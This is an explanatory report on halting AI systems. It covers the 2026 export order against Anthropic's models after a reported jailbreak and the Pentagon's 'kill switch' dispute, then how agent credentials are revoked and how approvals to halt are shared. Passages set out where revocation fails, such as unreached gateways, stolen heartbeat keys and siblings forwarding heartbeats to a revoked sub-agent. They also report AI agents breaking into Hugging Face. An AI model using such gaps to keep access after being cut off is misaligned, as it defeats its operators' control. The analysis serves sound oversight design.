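Besides a patch, Anthropic offered the government early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for government testing. The company presents these promises as partly a continuation of existing work and partly its own proposals. But they have little to do with the reported bypass, and Lutnick's second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), mentions Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". A party that can withdraw a model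 and decide when it returns, without anyone else's agreement, is in a strong position to ask for other things in the meantime.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce sends private "is informed" letters about semiconductors fairly regularly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but applying one to every foreign national was new.

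The central question is whether a person who sends a prompt to a model on Anthropic's servers and gets a reply has received an export. Giving someone the model's weights would probably be an export, but a Fable user never receives them. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 rule, potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

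The government has some reasonable replies. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the legal definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build software for a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. But Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers.

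Commerce could also argue that access to a model amounts to release because it might let a foreign laboratory extract the model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers to a huge number of prompts. Anthropic has often complained about laboratories doing this. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Skilled people can sometimes reconstruct a compiled program's source code, yet the rules on release to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled programs.

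Rozenshtein considers the authority at least plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. Their views differ less than this suggests, because Rozenshtein is most confident about the authority over weights and less confident that it covers a ban on all foreign use. The provision on military intelligence fits a ban on Canadians particularly poorly. Mayer Brown, however, thinks Commerce had factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do.

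Kessler told the committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary applications for export licences, but Commerce does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter, even one that stops a model worldwide.

One customer, Legion, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to building and running its platform, according to the complaint quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

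### When the supplier decides

A supplier can also withdraw a model for its own reasons. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, because SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, had bought the company. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, which gave Cursor and its customers eleven weeks to prepare. The announcement is evidence that a supplier will use its control over access when a customer changes owners, but it is not evidence of harm.

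Suppliers can be more selective than either example suggests, cutting off one customer without affecting the others. Axios' source close to Anthropic says that Anthropic had earlier revoked a global telecom company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls.

### The Pentagon's fear of a switch

The US military's dispute with Anthropic involved the fear that a supplier might withdraw a model from soldiers in the middle of an operation. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used a version of Claude called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked for a contract permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

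On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. He also said he might use a different law to compel Anthropic to supply its models without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

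The government argued that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the military had crossed its red lines. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote this in a four-page memo that contained all of the government's reasoning, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

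Anthropic submitted evidence that once a Claude model is running on the military's systems, it cannot access the model, change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The government offered no evidence in reply. The model also does not change by itself. To alter it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Only the contract barred the two prohibited uses, and there was no technical means of enforcing those prohibitions.

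By the time both sides asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, the government had stopped defending the claim about models already in use. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model and that the department could no longer trust the company not to do so. Judge Rita Lin replied that the department controls when it deploys any new model. The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's opaque AI model, so its only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company.

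In his memo, Michael also claimed that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in military operations. He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. If a commander had to wait for that call, Anthropic would hold a veto even with no means of switching the model off. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

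On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the designation violated the statute and was arbitrary. The department can still buy its AI elsewhere.

Anthropic also had to challenge a second designation, which Hegseth had made under another statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April that court refused to suspend the designation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested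 that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might justify the designation. They had not yet ruled when Lin did, but their comments indicate that other judges may give distrust more weight than she did.

Anthropic could end access to Fable in an evening because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could close to customers. It could not do the same to Claude Gov, because the military's copies ran on systems that Anthropic could not enter. A buyer who fears sudden withdrawal can remove much of the risk by insisting that the model run on systems its developer cannot enter. The buyer would still depend on whoever operates those systems, and Lin's findings concern only Anthropic.

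### Four risks of acting alone

These cases give uneven support to the usual worries about one-party control.

Honest error is hard to document. Michael's memo was wrong about what Anthropic could do, and Lin held that the company could readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had shown it the reasoning beforehand. But she also found that the government was retaliating, so the memo is a poor example of honest error. The June order may have been an honest mistake if Anthropic is right that the bypass exposed nothing other models could not do, but that remains unproven without the government's evidence. The court record also includes a small, more innocent incident, in which nobody had decided to cut anyone off. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, and its safeguards blocked some of the agency's legitimate requests until Anthropic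 worked with the agency to fix the problem.

In the Pentagon case, one court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. The officials' conduct does not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. Only days before Hegseth labelled the company a danger to national security, he had threatened to compel it to keep supplying its models. The morning after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

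Retaliation is only a suspicion in the June case. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. But Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and an administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The White House had also been discussing cooperation on Mythos with Anthropic as recently as April.

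Coercion is easier to see, because neither side disputes the sequence of events. Officials asked Anthropic to act, it did not do what they wanted, and they imposed a legal requirement backed by criminal penalties. Whether that was improper depends on how serious the danger was. The episode also affected other companies. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they stay out of the government's voluntary scheme for reviewing new ones. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had just seen the government impose restrictions on a competitor.

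The June order is the clearest example of a halt that went further than its reason required. The reported problem was a way to get help with certain cybersecurity tasks, and the legal ground concerned military intelligence services in a few countries, but Lutnick's letter covered every use of both models by every foreigner. Because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, the halt reached everyone, including American organisations using Mythos 5 for defence. Commerce might have asked for a block on the particular technique instead. Anthropic eventually built roughly that, but it took time, and officials thought they had none.

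Hegseth's order was also far too broad, though no technical obstacle required that. He barred military contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military, and the government later conceded that no statute allowed this.

In both disputes, withdrawing the model harmed users who depended on it, although the size of the harm is uncertain. Federal agencies began removing Claude within hours of Trump's post. The Department of Health and Human Services was disabling its version and had to tell staff to work out what depended on Claude and what might replace it. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin of terminated contracts and workflows "thrown into disarray". In June, Legion said it had lost a model at the core of its business. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have built much around it. Losing a model that hospitals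 or banks had used for two years would be a more serious test of how much withdrawal harms users.

Some of those who lost access in June were defending software. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* is by Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, whose Firefox team used an early version of Mythos to find and fix 271 bugs in a single release. That is a reason to think withdrawing such a model itself harms security. The bugs came from earlier work with a preview model, so they don't show how much harm these 18 days did.

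OpenAI's notice to Cursor mostly illustrates two fears, that a supplier could use access as leverage against a rival and that it could cut off customers who had no part in the dispute. The notice alone is not enough to establish that either happened.

### The case for a single holder

One party acting alone can withdraw a model before a committee could meet. Amazon raised the alarm on a Thursday night, and Fable was offline by the end of Friday, even though officials had spent much of the day trying to persuade Anthropic to act voluntarily. If the rule had required Anthropic's consent, the model would have stayed up. Anthropic stood to lose customers by withdrawing Fable and believed its safeguards were sound, so it was badly placed to judge a warning about them. Three departments might well have agreed with Lutnick, but someone would have had to find the right officials in each and explain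 the jailbreak to them that afternoon, and the delay would have mattered if Sacks was right about the danger.

Speed is a good reason to let one party begin a halt, but a much weaker reason to let that party keep it in place for 18 days without anyone else checking the evidence. That is plenty of time to ask someone else to check it.

The other attraction of letting one party withdraw a model is clear responsibility, and the events of 2026 partly support this. Lutnick signed the letter, so Legion knew whose decision to challenge and Congress knew which department to question. Hegseth announced his reasons under his own name, and Lin could compare them with the reasons the government gave later. If a committee of six had decided, each member could have blamed the other five, and a court would have struggled to determine why the group acted.

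A single decision-maker can also avoid blame if the decision is secret. The June letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it four days later. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, and he attributed the analysis to another part of his department. Krikorian wants any future shutdown to have a published threshold, a written reason, a way to contest it and an independent check. Most of these requirements could be met with one person giving the order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process grounded in technical facts. In June it objected to how the government used its power, only days after calling for such a power itself.

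Requiring more signatures does not guarantee a second opinion either. For Hegseth's formal designation of Anthropic, the law required him to consult other officials, determine in writing that milder measures were not reasonably available, and explain to congressional committees which ones he had considered. Two senior officials recommended the designation based on a third official's memo. All three worked for Hegseth, who had announced the outcome on social media four days before he signed the designation. His six letters to the committees were identical, and none discussed a milder measure. An approver can act as a check only if they are able to refuse, which is difficult when their superior has already announced the outcome publicly.

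## How is an AI agent's access revoked, and how fast does revocation take effect?

Revocation can take effect in less than a second or after more than an hour, depending mostly on how services check credentials.

### One credential, from issue to refusal

Suppose the wholesaler's agent orders stock through a supplier's online purchasing service. The service uses OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account. Blycha and colleagues list OAuth's newest version among the current tools for authenticating agents. After the wholesaler approves the agent's access, the supplier's authorisation server issues two credentials, an access token and a refresh token. The agent presents the access token with every order and uses the refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires.

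*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way to cancel an access token or a refresh token. The software holding the token sends a request to the authorisation server, which marks the token invalid. The account's owner can also withdraw its approval, and the server can cancel tokens in response to a security threat. The standard requires servers to be able to cancel refresh tokens, but only recommends that they be able to cancel access tokens. If the supplier's server can't cancel access tokens, the agent can go on placing orders until its current one expires.

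Whether a revocation takes effect at the agent's next order depends on the kind of access token. Some tokens are reference numbers that the purchasing service has to look up with the authorisation server. *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) specifies a query that returns whether the token is still active and what it permits. A service that sends this query for every order will detect a revocation at the next one. Other tokens are self-contained. They carry the agent's permissions and an expiry time, usually under the issuer's digital signature, and the service can check them without contacting any other system. However, this check cannot distinguish a revoked token from a valid one. The same problem arises if the service looked up a reference number ten minutes ago and is reusing the saved result.

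Revocation can also be delayed when one company confirms who a user is and another issues the token. Businesses often sign in to outside services through a central identity provider. If the wholesaler closes the agent's account with that provider, the supplier's tokens may stay valid until someone tells the supplier. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, defines a request for notifying the supplier.

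### Access passed to sub-agents

The purchasing agent might create a sub-agent to compare prices and let it read the supplier's catalogue but not place orders. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, would enforce such limits centrally. A sub-agent's rights must be a strict subset of its parent's, its credential cannot outlast the parent's, and revoking the parent's credential invalidates all its descendants' credentials at once. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests that each token refer to its parent token, so that a service can check the whole chain. Revoking a token then invalidates every token below it, but each check takes longer as the chain grows.

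Cutting off every descendant goes too far if some of them also work for someone else. *VERA* (2026) treats delegation as a network of links and defines what a revocation should remove:

S = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

Here G is the set of all links, R is the set of revoked links, and "reach" means everything that a chain of valid links connects to a source of authority. S is everything that had such a chain before the revocation and has none afterwards. If the price-comparing agent got its catalogue access from both the purchasing agent and the wholesaler's accounts department, it keeps that access when the purchasing agent loses its own.

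If one agent has a problem, it may make sense to restrict the agents it delegated to before anyone revokes access. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes linking security alerts about one agent to the others in the same workflow, whose credentials may still be valid. This could be useful while the holders are still deciding what to do.

### Revocations that only appear to have worked

Some services can still accept a token after the authorisation server has reported it revoked. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge this propagation delay and ask implementers to minimise it, but set no maximum. The server also returns the same success code when it receives an invalid token, so an operator who submits the wrong string may believe that the agent has lost its access.

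Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a revocation notice doesn't reach every system that enforces it. They put an agent's tools behind eight gateways, which decide whether to let a call through, and each gateway had stored the agent's permission. The revocation notice went to two relay servers, each responsible for four gateways. Both relays confirmed receipt and saved the notice, but the researchers had blocked the connection between the second relay and its gateways. They then sent 225 calls. The four gateways that hadn't received the notice let through all 112 calls that reached them, and each call created a file or a database record. The result was identical in 30 repetitions on each of two separately built sets of 16 cloud machines. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call.

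About half the calls got through because the second relay served half the gateways. As Liu and colleagues say, this is no estimate of how often such failures happen. It does show how little a confirmation can mean. They divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's system queues a notice.
3. The relay acknowledges the notice.
4. The relay stores the notice.
5. Every gateway enforces it.
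6. No further effects occur.

In the experiment, the agent's authority still worked at half the gateways after the first four stages had succeeded. To detect the failure, the operator would have needed a receipt from every gateway and a separate check for new files and records. Even those would cover only the gateways the operator knew about.

In another of their tests, a live agent lost its authority partway through each of ten file and database tasks, each run twice. When the gateway enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls in total, and all of them failed. When the revocation notice did not get through, it made 344 more calls, 145 of which changed something. The refusals also seem to have made the agent stop sooner.

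No protocol can deliver a revocation notice to a gateway that is cut off from the network, so an agent loses access there only if its credential stops working without one.

### Three ways to limit the delay

A service can check a credential's status with the issuer, either directly or through a published list of revoked credentials. The issuer can instead grant tokens that last only a few minutes and refuse to renew them. A third method makes each credential valid only while the parent agent continues to send a periodic signal, called a heartbeat. The table gives the longest time a revoked credential can keep working under each method, with two rows for status checks because saved answers affect that time so much.

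| Method | Longest survival while the network works | When the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Live check on every call | Until the next call | The service must refuse everyone or rely on old answers |
| Revocation list that the service downloads | Until the service fetches an updated list | If the service trusts its old list, the credential works until it expires |
| Short-lived tokens, not renewed | The rest of the token's life, so up to five minutes for a five-minute token | The limit stays the same, but legitimate agents cannot renew either |
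| Heartbeat from the parent | About 40 seconds at the recommended settings | The limit stays the same, but legitimate agents that cannot hear from their parent also stop |

The live check is the fastest while everything works, but each call has to wait for the issuer's answer, and an issuer outage affects every service that depends on it. Short-lived tokens avoid a check on every call but need frequent renewal. If 1,000 sub-agents each needed a new token every 40 seconds, the issuer would handle 25 renewals a second. With heartbeats, the parent signs one small message every ten seconds and sends it to all the sub-agents.

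### Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes this last method for agents that create many sub-agents. The parent has a private key for signing heartbeats, and each service saves the matching public key in advance. The scheme divides time into numbered intervals. In each interval, the parent computes a short digest of its public key and the interval's number, signs the digest and sends it to its sub-agents.

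When a sub-agent requests access to a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with its latest heartbeat, using its own private key. The service then checks that the heartbeat is recent enough, that the parent signed it, that the sub-agent's credential belongs to that parent, and that the sub-agent's signature is genuine. It can make these checks with the saved key and its own clock. To revoke access, the operator stops the parent, and the last heartbeat soon becomes too old.

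If W is the longest time a sub-agent can keep its access after the parent stops, then

W ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

where W_max is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. The recommended interval is 10 seconds, with a maximum age of 30. Suppose the parent sends a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and the operator stops it one second later. The service accepts heartbeats from the current interval and the three before it, so this one works until 12:00:40, which is 39 seconds after the shutdown. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds at these settings.

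The largest test of nested agents had 49 agents in four levels: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. Stopping the root cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, with settings that gave a limit of 20 seconds. The services have to check more signatures as the hierarchy gets deeper.

A smaller test measured what agents can do before they lose access. After the operator shut down their parent agent, five workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 tool calls in about 45 seconds, and their tokens were still valid for almost another hour. Workers with heartbeat credentials made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second, and at that rate one-hour tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls. Even 48 calls could do a lot of damage if each one can send a payment.

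Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement over OAuth by comparing 40 seconds with the one-hour lifetime of a token that no service checks live. Compared with five-minute tokens, the improvement is about sevenfold, and a live check on every call would revoke access faster than heartbeats while the network worked. The tests ran on a single workstation, partly over a simulated network. In one test, an agent two levels below the root lost access after 8.16 seconds, although the stated maximum was 8. Deochake counts this as a pass, and the excess may be measurement error.

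*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts that the scheme revokes access down a hierarchy if its assumptions about timing and keys hold. Someone who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and services will accept them until they receive a message over the network to reject that key. Deochake would keep the key in secure hardware. A service whose clock runs slow accepts old heartbeats for longer, and a lag greater than W_max breaks the guarantee.

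The services can work offline, but the sub-agents must keep receiving heartbeats from their parent. At the recommended settings, every legitimate sub-agent freezes after 40 seconds without heartbeats, whether the parent crashed or its operator stopped it on purpose. In a simulation that randomly dropped 10% of heartbeats, only 0.15% of legitimate attempts failed. Real outages are more disruptive because they tend to block many messages in a row.

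Giving sub-agents three heartbeats in advance reduced those failures to 0.01%. Deochake says this doesn't weaken safety, because the operator can replace the parent's key. But offline services won't receive the new key, and a sub-agent with 30 seconds of future heartbeats could keep its access for about 70 seconds instead of 40.

Revocation looks even weaker when it targets a single sub-agent. The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that sub-agent and keep sending them to its siblings. But the siblings receive the same signed message, and nothing in it limits who may use it, so any of them could pass it to the revoked sub-agent. One of the paper's distribution methods has agents forward heartbeats to one another.

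### Actions already under way

Work that an agent has already started may still finish after every service refuses its credentials. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that makes a reservation with a provider and places a job in a queue. The operator gets confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its program exit. But the queue has already accepted the job, so a remote worker can still act on the reservation. Similarly, the wholesaler's supplier might ship forty cases even though the agent lost all its access an hour earlier.

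MCP and A2A, the two main protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, treat cancellation as a request, so a confirmation does not prove that the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang propose that every provider set up a "fence", which rejects any later action that depends on the cancelled authority, and account for any actions that got through beforehand. In their small test suite, a scheduled action still went through in two runs with cancellation alone and in one run where the operator withdrew the authority but no provider had a fence. When the operator withdrew the authority and the provider had a fence, the provider rejected the action.

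If a provider does not answer, the system reports the outcome as indeterminate, however long the operator waits. This is accurate, but it allows one uncooperative supplier to prevent the wholesaler from ever confirming that the agent's work has ended.

### The total time to stop

The time from the start of the harm until it ends is at most the sum of four parts:

total time = detection + decision + propagation + completion

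The time it takes to revoke access has four parts. Detection ends when someone who can act knows about the problem, and decision ends when enough holders have approved a revocation. Propagation ends when every service refuses the credential, and completion ends when work already under way has finished. Deochake's own sum includes only detection time and how long the credential survives, so it leaves out the time taken by the vote and any queued jobs.

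Suppose the wholesaler takes five minutes to notice that its agent is buying too much, the holders take ten minutes to vote, and orders in the queue take five minutes to clear. The supplier checks self-contained one-hour tokens offline, so a revoked token works until it expires. In the worst case, where the agent renewed its token just before the revocation, stopping it takes 80 minutes. The table shows how much time a faster vote and faster propagation would save.

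| | Ten-minute vote | One-minute vote |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, checked offline | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Heartbeats with a 40-second limit | 20 minutes 40 seconds | 11 minutes 40 seconds |

Making the vote ten times faster saves nine minutes, which is 11% of the total time with one-hour tokens and 44% with heartbeats. The gap is smaller on average, because tokens revoked at random moments have a mean of half an hour left. The wholesaler should therefore deal with its one-hour tokens before trying to speed up its holders' vote.

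*VERA* estimates the harm from such delays by multiplying the agent's rate of activity by the sum of the token's lifetime and the time the notice takes to arrive. If the wholesaler's agent places one order a minute, it can place about 60 more after the holders vote to stop it, but at most one more with heartbeats.

### When the party that sees the harm cannot stop the agent

Detection takes longer when the victim and the agent's operator are different organisations. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face could cancel those credentials and block access to its own systems, but it could not halt the agents.

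Hugging Face also didn't know whom to ask to cut off the agents. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company had not determined which model powered them, or whether it was hosted or open-weight. If it was hosted, its provider could have cut them off. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack only to an "AI agent framework" on 20 July. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source, but Perez notes that it needed four more days to trace them.

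Cutting the time revocation takes to propagate from an hour to 40 seconds would have shortened those four days by only about 1%. Hugging Face's own defences had already protected it, so the delay mattered mainly for anyone else the agents might have attacked.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes deployments by how much one organisation controls. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can act on all of them on its own. When organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none of them can do this, and the open internet has no central authority. Agreed rules could at least require each member to register its agents and name an emergency contact. A register would have been less useful to Hugging Face, because an intruding agent has no reason to identify itself.

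## How can a halt or a restoration be made to need several approvals?

A machine that enforces a k-of-n rule has to check who approved an order, usually with digital signatures. Each signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. The signer uses the private key to produce a signature for one message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that this private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the message since.

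Suppose the wholesaler, the software firm and the model provider agree that any two of them may halt or restore the purchasing agent. They can enforce this rule by counting separate signatures, splitting one key into pieces, or producing one signature jointly.

### Counting separate signatures

In a two-of-three multi-signature scheme, each of the three holders has a separate private key. The enforcing system (the program or device that carries out the order) stores the three public keys and the threshold of two. It acts only on an order with valid signatures from two different keys. The Update Framework, an open specification for protecting software updates, has implementers count each key once, however many times its signature appears. Otherwise, one holder could approve twice.

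This scheme has no shared key to steal, and anyone who has the order and the list of public keys can see who approved it. If a holder loses a key or leaves, someone has to change the list on every enforcing system. Checking takes slightly longer with each extra signature, but *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, says that waiting for people to respond may take longer than the cryptography.

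### Splitting one key

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, starts from a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, one for each possible group of five, and every scientist would carry 252 keys.

Shamir's scheme uses algebra instead of locks. A dealer chooses a straight line whose height at x = 0 is the secret number, then gives each holder the line's height at a different nonzero value of x. Any two holders can work out the line from their two points and read off the secret. One holder alone cannot, because many different lines pass through a single point.

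Take 11 as the secret and do all the arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The dealer picks a slope at random, say 3, so the line is

f(x) = 11 + 3x (mod 17)

The wholesaler gets f(1) = 14. The software firm gets f(2) = 17, which becomes 0. The model provider gets f(3) = 20, which becomes 3.

The wholesaler and the model provider can recover the secret from the first and third shares. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the height changes by 3 − 14 = −11, which is 6 modulo 17. Those are two steps, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 14 − 3 = 11.

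The wholesaler alone cannot learn anything about the secret from its share of 14. For example, the secret could be 0 if the slope were 14, or 1 if the slope were 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all are equally likely. The wholesaler could try all 17 in this example, but real keys come from a range too large to search. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

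The weakness of this method is that the holders have to reassemble the key to use it. Shamir imagines a company whose cheque-signing machine reads any three executives' cards, rebuilds the signature key, signs and then destroys the key. He points out that the machine stores no secret, so nobody needs to guard it against inspection. It must still be protected from tampering, because anyone who made it keep a copy of the key could sign alone from then on. The cheque also carries an ordinary company signature, so the bank can't tell which executives took part.

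A dealer can add a holder by handing out another point on the line, such as f(4) = 6. When a holder leaves, the dealer can draw a new line through the same secret and give the others new shares. With f(x) = 11 + 5x, the three shares become 16, 4 and 9. An old share combined with a new one then gives the wrong secret. For example, the wholesaler's old 14 and the model provider's new 9 give 8 instead of 11. But any two old shares still give 11, so the group must change the secret itself if two former holders kept their shares.

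### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature lets the holders sign with a shared key without ever assembling it. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which each holder keeps a Shamir share of the key. In the first round, each participating holder picks secret random numbers and publishes values that commit it to them. In the second, a coordinator sends the participants the order and everyone's commitments, and each holder returns a number calculated from the order, its share and its random numbers. The coordinator adds these numbers to complete the signature.

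This works because the secret is a weighted sum of the shares. For the holders at x = 1 and x = 3, the weights are 10 and 8, and 10 × 14 + 8 × 3 = 164, which is 11 modulo 17. In simplified form, a signature is a random mask plus the product of the key and a "challenge", a number that depends on the message. Suppose the challenge is 5, the wholesaler's mask is 2 and the model provider's mask is 6.

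- The wholesaler sends 2 + 5 × 10 × 14 = 702, which is 5 modulo 17.
- The model provider sends 6 + 5 × 8 × 3 = 126, which is 7.
- The coordinator adds them and gets 12.

One signer with the whole key, 11, and the combined mask, 8, would have got 8 + 5 × 11 = 63, which also reduces to 12. The two holders have therefore produced the same signature without anyone calculating the whole key. The masks stop the coordinator from working out either share.

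A trusted dealer can create the key, split it among the holders and delete the original, but the holders then have to trust that the dealer deleted it. The holders can instead generate their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists anywhere.

| | Multi-signature | Secret sharing | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the whole key ever in one place? | There is no shared key | Yes, at set-up and at every use | Only at set-up, and only with a dealer |
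| Can outsiders see who approved? | Yes | No | No |
| How does the group replace a holder? | It changes the list of public keys on every enforcing system | It deals new shares of the same key | It deals new shares, and the public key stays the same |

FROST has a practical drawback for halts. If one of the chosen signers stops responding, the attempt fails and the coordinator has to start again with someone else. In a multi-signature scheme, the enforcing system waits for any two signatures.

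Separate signatures seem the better default for halting an AI system, since they are simpler and record who approved the halt. A customer that wants to challenge a halt, as Legion did in June, needs to know who was responsible, and a joint signature would hide their identities unless the coordinator kept a separate record.

Threshold signatures are more useful where the enforcing system can never update its list. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes AI chips with public keys built permanently into their circuits. A group could replace its members by dealing new shares of the matching private key, whereas a permanent list of individual holders could never change. (It would need a method other than FROST, which produces a different type of signature from the one these chips would check.)

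### A halt order from request to effect

Suppose the wholesaler finds that its agent has ordered 400 cases when the limit is 40. The wholesaler drafts a halt order and sends it to the other two holders.

| Part of the order | Example | Why the order needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Purchasing agent 7, program version 3.2 | Nobody can use the approvals against another agent |
| Action and scope | Stop the program; revoke its purchasing and bank credentials | Approval for a small halt does not authorise a larger one |
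| Reason | 400 cases against a limit of 40, with a digest of the log | The holders can tell that they have the same evidence |
| Number | 18, following order 17 | Nobody can reuse an earlier order |
| Expiry | 2:30 p.m. today | The order cannot take effect after the situation has changed |

*AuthGuard-R* recommends that high-risk approvals name the exact robot, the version of its mission, the scope of the action and an expiry time. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, designs a similar record for deciding whether a halted agent may resume. The system fills in the time, the cause and a digest of the agent's recent activity. A digest is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. A human holder then adds a decision, a reason and a scope, and signs both parts together.

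A matching digest proves that two holders saw the same log, but not that the log is true. The model provider could check the log against the requests that reached its own servers, and the software firm could inspect the program directly. If both just trusted the wholesaler's log, their signatures would add little. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they are signing, so that they don't approve whatever the coordinator sends.

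A valid signature guarantees little about the decision itself, as Fernandez's tests illustrate. In a simulation, an automatic rule stood in for the human and decided 1,800 cases in which an agent had halted and could not recover by itself. The rule let the agent resume every time. A stricter version let it resume in 1,037 cases, refused in 727 and ordered a recalibration in the other 36. Every decision had a valid signature under both rules.

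Once two holders have signed, the enforcing system makes its own checks before it acts:

1. Each signature matches the order and a public key on the list.
2. Each signer is still a holder.
3. At least two different holders have signed.
4. The order's number is the next in sequence.
5. The order has not expired.

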